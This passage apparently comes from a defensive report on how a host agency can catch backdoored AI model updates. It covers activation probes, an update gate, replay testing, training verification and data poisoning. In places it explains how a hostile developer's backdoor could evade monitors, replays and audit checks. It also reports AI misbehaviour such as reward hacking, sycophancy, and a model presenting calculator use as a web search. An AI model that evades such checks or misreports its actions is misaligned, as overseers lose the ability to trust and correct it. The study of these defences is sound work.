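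The agency can use a cruder version of the same idea by rewriting requests before they reach the assistant. A trusted program could replace the names of projects and contractors with neutral labels, then restore the names in the answer. A trigger such as "the Beech trial" would then never reach the assistant. But a trigger based on a topic or a coding task would still get through, because the assistant needs that information to do its work.

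Rewriting inputs also has theoretical limits. For classifiers, the 2022 paper discusses adding random noise to inputs. This works only if the host knows roughly how large a change activates the backdoor. A developer that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it, and enough noise to defeat any backdoor may make the model useless. For filters that edit prompts, Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive a certain kind of editing, some models will still respond to harmful prompts that a filter has edited in that way.

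Restricting what the assistant's answers can do is probably the agency's best protection, because it works even if monitoring fails. The agency could run all new programs on a network that connects only to approved addresses. A redirect to billing.northwind.invalid would then fail, regardless of which phrase had activated it. The agency could also forbid the assistant to supply encryption keys and use its own software to generate them, so nobody would have to recognize a predictable key.

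Such rules protect only against the harms they cover. A program could obey the network rule and still send the wrong person's tax record to an approved server. The rules would also burden programmers, who would have to request permission for every new address, and some would look for ways around the process.

### Monitoring internal activity

A host that can read the model's weights can also monitor its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes. These may reveal something missing from both the answer and the written reasoning, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

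The simplest monitor is a probe that looks for a known pattern in the activations. A typical probe calculates a weighted sum and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ > threshold

Here the a's are activations, and the w's are numbers that researchers fit using examples with and without the behavior. The calculation is short, so a probe can check every answer with little computing. The technical term for the shortcuts in Google's report is reward hacking. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time.

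A backdoor is harder to detect because the agency has no examples of it. The agency could plant harmless backdoors in copies of the assistant and train a probe on those, but the developer's backdoor may produce a different pattern.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method does not need examples of a particular behavior. Researchers train two copies of the model under study, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description. Both copies get a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. A good description therefore has to contain much of the information in the activations, in a form a person can read.

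On a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those using other methods. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which is encouraging for a host without access to it. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so an investigator has to confirm anything important by other means. The agency would also need enough computing power to train two more copies of the assistant, probably for each major update.

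If the weights are sealed, such a monitor has to run inside the protected environment. A developer that had to approve the monitor could train the next version of the model to avoid triggering it, much as Google's accidental penalty trained a model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

Anthropic now bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text. In an update published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey describes such monitoring as increasingly urgent because answers and written reasoning may reveal less in future. But his team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic reached that judgment about its own models, whose training it controls and can examine in detail. The agency knows much less about its assistant, so it should hold back an answer and have someone read it when an internal monitor raises an alarm,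 and still run the other checks when none does.

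## How should the host decide whether to accept an update?

Every check the agency can run can miss a backdoor, and the developer will still deliver another version next month. The agency therefore needs an update gate, a fixed series of checks with the grounds for refusal written down before anyone sees the results.

### Eight stages from delivery to full use

The gate starts with cheap checks and moves on to expensive ones. Programmers do not receive the new version's answers until stage 7.

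| Stage | What the agency does | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt | Hashes every file and compares the hashes with the developer's signed list | A damaged, incomplete or swapped delivery |
| 2. Brief | Confirms that the brief is specific and that somebody at the agency wanted each security-relevant change | Vague descriptions; unwanted changes that the developer admits to |
| 3. Safe loading | Opens the files on a machine with no network or secrets, and reads any changed code or chat template | Malicious code outside the weights |
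| 4. Fixed tests | Repeats the tests that every earlier version took | Lost abilities, new refusals, the return of old faults |
| 5. Diffs | Compares answers, token scores and, if it can read them, weights with earlier versions | Changes missing from the brief; some backdoors |
| 6. Replay | Gives the new version recorded requests and withholds its answers from users | Faults that recur in ordinary work |
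| 7. Small release | Sends 1% of live requests to the new version | Faults that depend on live tools, new topics or how people react |
| 8. Full release | Moves everyone to the new version and keeps the old snapshot ready | Rarer faults, after they have done some damage |

The brief needs more care than its place in the table suggests. Bulut assumed that the brief was correct. When the brief described the redirected web address as intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of 47 backdoored updates. A hostile developer could describe its sabotage as routine maintenance, such as moving some services to new addresses. Before testing begins, the agency should ask whoever runs those services whether they requested the move.

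The host should add to its fixed tests after every incident. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model for long-running tasks after it misbehaved, then built tests from the failures. Improvements on those tests led to safer behavior in actual use.

### Replaying recorded requests

The agency has a record of what its programmers really ask, which outside testers usually lack. OpenAI has measured how useful such records are. It removes the last answer from each of a set of conversations with its current model and has the next model write a new one. A grading model then counts the bad answers to forecast how often users will get them after release.

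In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked such forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about a tool. In 13 cases where a rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 7 times. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

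Replay predicted less well when little had changed. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. This weakness matters less to the agency, which mainly wants to know about large changes.

Replay also makes a test harder for the model to recognize. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from standard evaluations. This is strong evidence that an ordinary model can't tell replays from real use, but nobody had trained GPT-5.2 to look for replays. A hostile developer could build in a backdoor that starts working in July, and requests recorded in May would not activate it. To check for this, the agency can easily move the dates forward in some of the recorded requests.

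Outsiders can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They note that only AI developers have the best data, the private conversations. Inference-only custody can reverse this, because the host has the requests and a developer cut off from the host's machines has none.

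According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its experiments could not measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The agency could look for rarer faults by replaying a full day of 10 million requests, in which a one-in-a-million fault would appear about ten times. The logs already contain the old version's answers, so only the new version would have to run, which would take about one extra day of computing. The agency would still have to recognize the ten or so faulty answers, and the replay would miss any backdoor whose trigger nobody had typed that day.

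An assistant that uses tools is harder to replay. If it can edit real files and send real messages during the test, it could do the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the model lacked those resources.

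A replay that imitates the live service poorly can badly mislead the host. OpenAI tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The rate predicted from replay for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live service. The agency can reduce such differences by running the replay on the same software that will serve its programmers.

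### What the GPT-4o trial measured

Sending the new version a small share of requests tests it under live conditions while limiting the harm it can do. At 1% of traffic, it would receive 100,000 requests a day. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would appear about ten times on the first day, but a fault that affects one in a million would take about ten days to appear once. The agency should choose the requests at random so that it can compare the two versions fairly, although it may want to leave out its most sensitive systems until later.

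The sycophantic GPT-4o update had done well in such a trial, which OpenAI judged by measures such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI had also added those ratings as a reward in the update's training, so the trial was measuring the same approval the model had been trained to win. A larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result with more statistical confidence.

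A host can avoid this mistake by choosing at least one measure that the developer is unlikely to have trained for. For example, the agency could count how many of the assistant's changes its programmers undo within a week. The agency should also test the finished version rather than rely on the developer's tests of its parts. OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

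OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

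The agency could take both steps without the developer's help, because it controls the system prompt and keeps the old snapshot. But this fault was obvious and the product had an enormous number of users. A backdoor aimed at one contractor would not draw widespread public complaints within days.

OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to testers who were uneasy, and it has committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the metrics are good. The agency could let any reviewer hold an update for a week without proving a fault. This would sometimes delay a good update by a week, but reviewers who need proof before they can object will often have to stay silent.

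### How much a warning should count

If the gate gives each update a single verdict and is as accurate as Bulut's reviewer was when reading the weights, it would flag 85% of bad updates and 2.2% of clean ones. If one update in 100 is bad, then out of 10,000 updates the gate would flag 85 of the 100 bad ones and 218 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 85 of the 303 flagged updates, or 28%, would be bad.

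The general formula is

share of flagged updates that are bad = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of all updates that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The value of b makes a great difference:

| Share of updates that are bad | Chance that a flagged update is bad | Chance that a passed update is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 0.15% |
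| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 0.015% |

These rates only illustrate the calculation because they come from a small experiment on a small model. With 47 backdoored updates, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 72% and 93%, even for the same kind of backdoor. The developer could also choose a change that the reviewer never caught, such as one altered character in an address. If one update in 100 was bad, the chance of a bad update would then still be about 1% after a pass.

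The agency also has to weigh the costs. It should hold an update if

chance that it is bad × damage if it is bad > cost of doing without it

Suppose a successful backdoor would cost $50 million and a month without the update would cost $200,000. The agency should then hold any update with more than a 0.4% chance of being bad. If one update in 1,000 is bad, 96% of flags are false, but a flagged update still has a 4% chance of being bad. That is ten times the limit, so reviewers should not dismiss flags just because most are false.

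If the agency expects one update in ten to be bad, an update that passes the gate still has a 1.7% chance of being bad. That is over the limit, so the agency needs a better gate or a different developer.

Nobody can measure b for a particular developer in advance, so the agency has to estimate it from things like the company's ownership and any sign of government pressure. It should make this estimate before seeing the verdict, because otherwise a team that badly wants the update may decide after a flag that the developer was trustworthy all along.

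A flag should normally lead to more investigation. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a second flag would raise the probability that the update is bad from 28% to 94%. Real checks will often miss the same problems, so the agency should pair methods that examine different things, such as the model's weights and its answers to real requests.

### A developer that keeps trying

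Monthly updates give a hostile developer twelve chances a year. If it puts a new backdoor in every version, and the gate has an independent 85% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.85¹² ≈ 86%

If each backdoored version has a 15% chance of getting past the agency, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 56%. This assumes that the agency refuses each bad version it catches and then carries on as before. If it ended the contract as soon as it caught a backdoor, the developer would succeed only if its first attempt got through, so its chance would stay at 15%.

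The agency cannot end the contract over a mere flag, however. With a 2.2% false alarm rate, an honest developer has a 23% chance of at least one flag a year. Suppose investigators can prove half of the backdoors that the gate flags. Each attempt then has a 15% chance of getting through and a 42.5% chance of ending the contract. Otherwise, the agency refuses the version without proof and the developer can try again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

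0.15 / (0.15 + 0.425) ≈ 26%

At these odds, sabotage is worthwhile for the developer only if its gain from success would be at least about 2.8 times its loss from exposure. The agency can increase that loss by writing a large financial penalty into the contract and by agreeing with other hosts to share proven findings. Neither measure would do much to deter a government that had forced the company to cooperate.

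The attempts may not be independent either. A trick that gets past the gate once will probably work again. The developer could also learn from each refusal what the agency looks for, so the agency should describe the behavior it objects to without revealing how it found that behavior. An honest developer can usually fix a fault from that description, though it may need more help if it cannot reproduce the problem.

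### Microsoft's limited release of Grok 4

A gate can also lead to a restricted release. In 2025, for example, Microsoft restricted its release of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, shortly after its Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models on its Azure cloud as soon as they come out. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) reports that this time it spent July trying to provoke harmful behavior and then prepared a private preview. One unnamed source called some of the early results "very ugly". Azure opened the model to all its customers on September 29, the date given in schneider.im's *Microsoft Azure AI Foundry*, 82 days after xAI's release.

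Microsoft has confirmed the poor results, though not the "very ugly" description. Its model card, *Grok 4* (2025), states that Microsoft's tests found the model "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and sells directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety tests. Microsoft turned on its content filter by default, and the card tells customers to run their own evaluations before deploying the model. Given the timing, the test results likely caused the delay, although Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* mentions a month of safety work with xAI without attributing the delay to those results.

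This is good evidence that a host with a commercial interest in offering a model will sometimes slow its release and publish unflattering results. We can't conclude anything from it about hidden backdoors, because Grok 4's faults were not concealed and testers could trigger them.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) has a more formal approval process for USAi, its site where federal employees can try AI models. A GSA official told the news site FedScoop that the agency approves "model families" that pass its tests, and that a safety board also considers the results. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Grok remained off the site largely because of safety concerns. The GSA had earlier said that a model's absence was not a final decision.

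The agency needs to approve each snapshot, because a single version can introduce a backdoor. If it approved a whole model family, next month's coding assistant would already be approved because it belongs to the same family as this month's. Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models for biases that successive versions share, but also wants a new audit whenever the model changes.

### Approving some changes in advance

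The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some updates to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a new device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

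The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about an earlier edition of these rules, describes a system that highlights possible cancers in medical images. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the system to work faster, as long as its accuracy stays at or above a level fixed in advance. The manufacturer can put a version that is 20% faster and just as accurate straight into use, but it needs a new application for a version that works with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not include that change.

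Manufacturers have used the procedure for real updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on patients whose data was not used to train it. The manufacturer also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

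The agency could copy the FDA's practice of fixing limits in advance. For example, it could agree that an update to the assistant's knowledge of software libraries needs no committee meeting if it stays within set limits on errors and refusals. Unlike the FDA, which lets the manufacturer run the tests, the agency has to run them itself. It also has to keep the diffs and the replay for every update, since even an ordinary library update could contain a backdoor.

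The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each planned change with the original device and to consider the combined effect of all the changes. This guards against gradual decline. Suppose the host tolerates a drop of up to two percentage points in how often the assistant checks user input for malicious commands. If every monthly update lowers the rate by one point, each will pass a comparison with the month before, but after a year the rate will have fallen by twelve points. The host should therefore compare each update with the original version as well as the previous one.

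Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized between 2023 and 2025 had one. The researchers who did the count could not determine why. One possible reason, suggested by *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European rules, is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee.

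### When waiting is also dangerous

The European paper also notes that when approval is too burdensome, manufacturers often leave a model unchanged to avoid the paperwork. The model then becomes less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. A very strict approval process can therefore harm patients even if it blocks every bad update.

Most delays would only inconvenience the agency. If the full gate takes three weeks, programmers get each improvement three weeks late. But if it takes six weeks, the agency cannot finish checking one version before the next arrives, so it should skip some versions instead of rushing them all.

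Security fixes can be more urgent than other updates. Suppose researchers discover that a comment hidden in public code can make the assistant reveal passwords. The agency should first block such comments and remove the assistant's access to passwords, which it can do within hours and without new weights. If that is not enough, it may have to install an update before all the checks are complete.

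The earlier figures give a rough estimate of what this shortcut costs. Suppose one update in 100 is bad and a shortened gate catches only 50% of bad updates instead of 85%, with the same false alarm rate. The chance that a passed update is bad rises from 0.15% to 0.51%. With $50 million at stake, the extra risk costs about $180,000 on average. If leaving the flaw open for three more weeks would cost more than that, the agency should take the shortcut.

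But a hostile developer could invent an emergency, or plant a flaw and then offer to fix it. If one emergency update in ten is bad, the same shortcut costs about $1.85 million. The agency should therefore reproduce the flaw on its current version before agreeing to hurry, and demand an update that fixes only that flaw.

Even an emergency update should go through the hash check, safe loading, the fixed tests and a short replay, all of which can run within a day if the agency has prepared them. The update can then enter service with fewer permissions than usual while the remaining checks continue. If the agency finds something suspicious, it can return to the old snapshot and keep its temporary blocks in place.

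## What could evidence about training add, and who can demand it?

The update gate examines a finished model, but the developer also has records of how it was made. These could be very useful to the agency, because a backdoor that is hard to recognize in the weights may be easy to spot in the training data, where the trigger and the harmful answer can appear together in readable text.

The agency could ask for five kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

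| Evidence | What it can rule out | Main cost | What the developer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Nothing, if the developer lies | Staff time | A summary it chooses |
| Signed records of data and code | Later changes to the records | Hashing and storage | Hashes, and single files on request |
| Everything needed to repeat a run | A false account of the data, code or settings | Up to a second run | Starting model, data, code and settings |
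| Proof that a claimed run produced the weights | The same, without showing the host the data | Slower training or heavy computing | Hashes, and often the training method |
| Host does the last stage of training | Tampering by the developer in that stage | Computers, staff and data | Weights that the host can train |

### Documentation and signed records

A developer's documentation usually describes its data sources and safety tests in general terms. If the developer is honest, reviewers can use it to decide where to look. A hostile developer can write whatever it likes, although a false statement may give the agency grounds for a lawsuit later.

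Signed records commit the developer to details before it knows which ones the agency will ask about. Every night during training, the developer could hash the day's data, code and saved weights and send the result to the agency. Software can combine the hashes of a billion documents by hashing them in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, until only one hash, called the Merkle root, remains. To prove later that a document was in the set, the developer reveals that document and about 30 hashes, while the other documents stay secret.

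Nightly hashes would expose anyone who removed poisoned examples after training, because the cleaned dataset would no longer match the recorded hashes. But a dishonest developer could hash a clean dataset and train on a different one. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) warns that a developer could even invent consistent records of a run that never happened. Somebody has to check the training itself to confirm that the recorded run produced the delivered weights.

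### Repeating a fine-tuning run

Repeating a large model's entire training would cost about as much as the original training. A monthly update may be a much cheaper fine-tuning run, which the agency could repeat if it had the starting model, the data in its original order, the code, the settings and the random seeds.

In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) tested a shortcut called proof-of-training-steps, which checks training while it happens. In each training step, a model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its weights once.

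1. The trainer performs a step and gives the auditor the new weights, along with the batch and settings it claims to have used.
2. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights, but updates only the last layer or the last few layers.
3. The auditor compares the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if

distance between the auditor's weights and the trainer's weights ≥ ε

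The threshold ε comes from repeated honest runs. Seddik and colleagues tried this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer secretly poisoned part of a batch so that the model would refuse legitimate requests containing a trigger. When a quarter of the batch was poisoned, one training step made the models refuse 69% to 88% of such requests.

In three of the four models, the last layer differed noticeably from the auditor's version when only 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, the difference became noticeable at 50%, but checking a few more layers revealed smaller amounts of poisoning. The check sometimes took only a third as long as the training step. Hiding extra poisoned steps from the auditor made the discrepancy larger.

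This is promising for small fine-tuning runs. However, Seddik and colleagues report how far the weights diverged, but not how often an auditor would catch an attack or wrongly accuse an honest trainer. The trainer and auditor need identical hardware, and the method does not suit LoRA, because LoRA leaves the layers that the method checks unchanged. The method also detects only lies about the training. If the developer openly hands over the poisoned batch, the auditor's result will match the developer's, so the agency has to examine the data as well.

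### Why repeated runs rarely match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 4 to 1,000. It rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order can vary with the chip, the software and the timing.

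Each training step builds on the last, so small differences can accumulate. Runs that start from different random weights end up with quite different models, and *SciCheck* (2026) notes that the results are equally valid. But an auditor who starts from a saved state and uses the same batches can reproduce a few steps almost exactly. A developer can also force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights.

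Without a fixed order, the auditor has to know how much honest runs differ. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured this on ten types of graphics chip. They compare gradients, the lists of numbers that tell training how to adjust each weight. The auditor repeats a stretch of training, then calculates one gradient from the weights it reached and another from the weights the developer claims. It ranks the differences between the two by size and requires, at 23 points in the ranking,

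difference ≤ 3 × largest difference at that point in honest runs

Checking many points keeps an overall average from hiding a large change to a few weights. In one experiment, an attacker pushed a model with 4 billion weights toward chosen wrong answers, as hard as each check allowed. The attack succeeded 86% of the time with no check. Every attack succeeded when the auditor used a single overall distance on stretches of 2,000 steps, but none succeeded against the new test. The new test rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches, even when the data or hardware differed from those used to set its limits.

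Checking a random 5% of the stretches required 14.3% more computing, but gave any particular stretch a one in twenty chance of being checked. In a related trial, the attacker altered only 100 steps for each answer it wanted to change. All ten attacks on an image model succeeded, and its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. A developer that fitted such an attack into one stretch would usually escape detection.

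Su and colleagues deter cheating with a deposit that the trainer forfeits if caught, but a deposit, like the contract penalties discussed earlier, would do little to deter a foreign state. The agency should therefore have someone replay the entire fine-tuning run.

### Checking a run without seeing the data

A developer may refuse to show the agency its data but agree to let a neutral party see it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data center, trusted by both sides, that receives the complete training record and reruns parts of the training. This would give the agency a verdict without revealing anything to the developer's competitors.

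Another approach runs the checks on the developer's machines. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a program that records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, along with a hash of the batch. The program signs each record and links it to the previous one. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps. These checks made training at most 19% slower for a model with 2 billion weights.

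If the developer uses undeclared data in k steps, the chance that none of them is among the repeated steps is

0.99ᵏ

That chance is 8% for 250 steps and 0.7% for 500. Putting all the poisoned examples into ten steps would raise it to 90%. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that models need more poisoned examples when each batch contains many of them. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn a backdoor.

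The weak point is that the checking program runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. This protection may be enough for an academic leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but the agency should not rely on it against a state.

A zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check a calculation without seeing its secret inputs, avoids this assumption. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to updates. The host sees hashes of the starting model, the final model, the data and the rules for using it. The proof fails if the developer swapped an example, skipped a step or changed a setting. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof often reveals the training method, because the checker must know which procedure to verify.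 The proof also hides the examples, so the agency would still need someone it trusts to read them.

These proofs take a lot of computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that needs about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 29 days, almost the whole month between updates. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that needs less computing but shows only that the final model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. That would reveal little about a backdoor, because the auditor's inputs probably wouldn't contain the trigger.

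An earlier estimate put the extra work of proving training from scratch at about 500,000 times the work of the training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they expect to add 2% to 10%. It proves randomly chosen pieces of the run, and a device trusted by the auditor records messages between the developer's machines, which makes it much harder to pass off an invented run as real. They think a working prototype is about three years away. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or architectures that use only some of a model's weights for each token, and many leading models use both.

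Attestation could in principle cover training too, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current protected hardware is usually impractical for large-scale training of the most powerful models.

### Doing the last stage of training

The agency could avoid much of this by fine-tuning the assistant itself. The developer would deliver a base model, and the agency would train it on approved code using its own machines. The developer could not tamper with that stage, but it could have planted a backdoor in the base model.

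Training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

Even so, the agency would gain a lot by taking one base model a year and making the monthly updates itself. A hostile developer would then have one chance a year to compromise the model instead of twelve. The agency would also produce the clean updates that Bulut's and Khilar's detection methods need for comparison.

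To train its own version of the model, the agency would need specialist staff, suitable computers and good training data, and that version might write worse code than the developer's. The developer would have to supply weights the agency can train, or allow training inside the sealed environment. The agency would also become responsible for its own training data, which a contractor could poison.

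### When the developer does not know about the poison

Souly and colleagues, at UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, ran the 250-document experiment mentioned earlier. They found that the success of poisoning depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. The same number worked on the largest models as on the smallest, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The backdoor in the main experiment only made models write gibberish, so subtler sabotage could require a different number of documents.

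If an outsider poisons the data, every check described so far could still pass, because the developer would have trained on exactly the data it declared and signed for it honestly. There is also too much data for a person to read. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens. If the documents averaged 1,700 tokens, someone reading one a minute without a break would need almost 300 years.

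Full records are most useful after someone discovers the trigger phrase. The developer can then search its data for the phrase, find out when the document containing it arrived, and tell every host which versions were trained on that document. For this to work, the developer must keep the data for as long as any of those versions is in service.

The records also need protection. Sending their hashes to the agency every night stops an employee from rewriting last month's records, but an employee who controls both the logging program and the signing key can still record false data as it arrives.

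### Asking before signing the contract

For most hosts, the contract is the only way to get any of this evidence. A Pentagon guide to acquiring rights in AI systems, published in August 2025, advises buyers who plan to retrain a model to settle how they will secure rights to the training data, weights and documentation. But it does not specify who will do the retraining. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, considers this the first question to resolve, because a customer that can retrain a model may also be able to remove restrictions the developer built in.

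The agency would have less bargaining power if it asked for training records only after its programmers had come to depend on the assistant. The Pentagon has had a similar problem with its aircraft. Trope quotes a 2006 report in which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Air Force lacked the technical data rights it needed to maintain its C-17 transport planes at its own depots. Some suppliers refused to provide the data. The GAO advised the Pentagon to secure such rights early, when it has the most bargaining power.

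The contract could require nightly hashes, a search of the training data within a day of any request, and a neutral auditor's replay of every fine-tuned update. A small agency may not get all of this. Trope expects many developers to refuse to bid if the Pentagon demands the right to retrain models as it likes.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had powers over developers of general-purpose models that ordinary customers lack. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

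Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The power to make these requests belongs to the Commission, so a host cannot use it to order a developer to open its records. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people, who could hardly examine every monthly update from every developer.

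It is also unclear which updates would require a new examination. Abraham and Bucknall note that AI rules, including the EU's, often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a developer must disclose a change or re-evaluate the model. A definition based on the amount of new data or computing would miss a backdoor made with a few hundred documents. The agency can avoid the problem in its own contract by treating the model as a new version whenever the hash of its weights changes.

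### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer can also invite an outside group to examine it. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, unusually broad access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

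Anthropic kept the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material.

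METR was also free to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risks from the models available in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's study is much better than a developer's own account, but a reader has to trust METR's judgment of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR also did not set out to look for backdoors. The agency could commission a similar assessment of its developer's training, with the same right to disclose what the developer had removed. A hostile developer could decline, or show the assessors false records.

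### Why developers refuse

Trade secrets are the developer's most convincing reason to refuse to share evidence about training. Training data and methods can be worth more to a competitor than the finished weights, and Trope describes how AI companies protect their most valuable technology by keeping it a "black box". Security is also a reasonable concern, because a thief could steal any extra copy of the data or saved weights. Both are good reasons to use a neutral auditor instead of sending everything to the host.

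Storage and cost are stronger objections for a new model than for a small update. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that saving the weights after each of 100 steps would take 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights. Their proposed checks would add $2–10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. In Su and colleagues' fine-tuning example, the saved states for a million steps take about 46 gibibytes, because the trainer saves only the 25 million weights that the update changes, and only once every 2,000 steps. Saving them after every step would take about 91 tebibytes.

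An honest developer may therefore have good reasons to keep its training data from the agency. It would find it much harder to justify refusing to send nightly hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the data and take very little work to produce.
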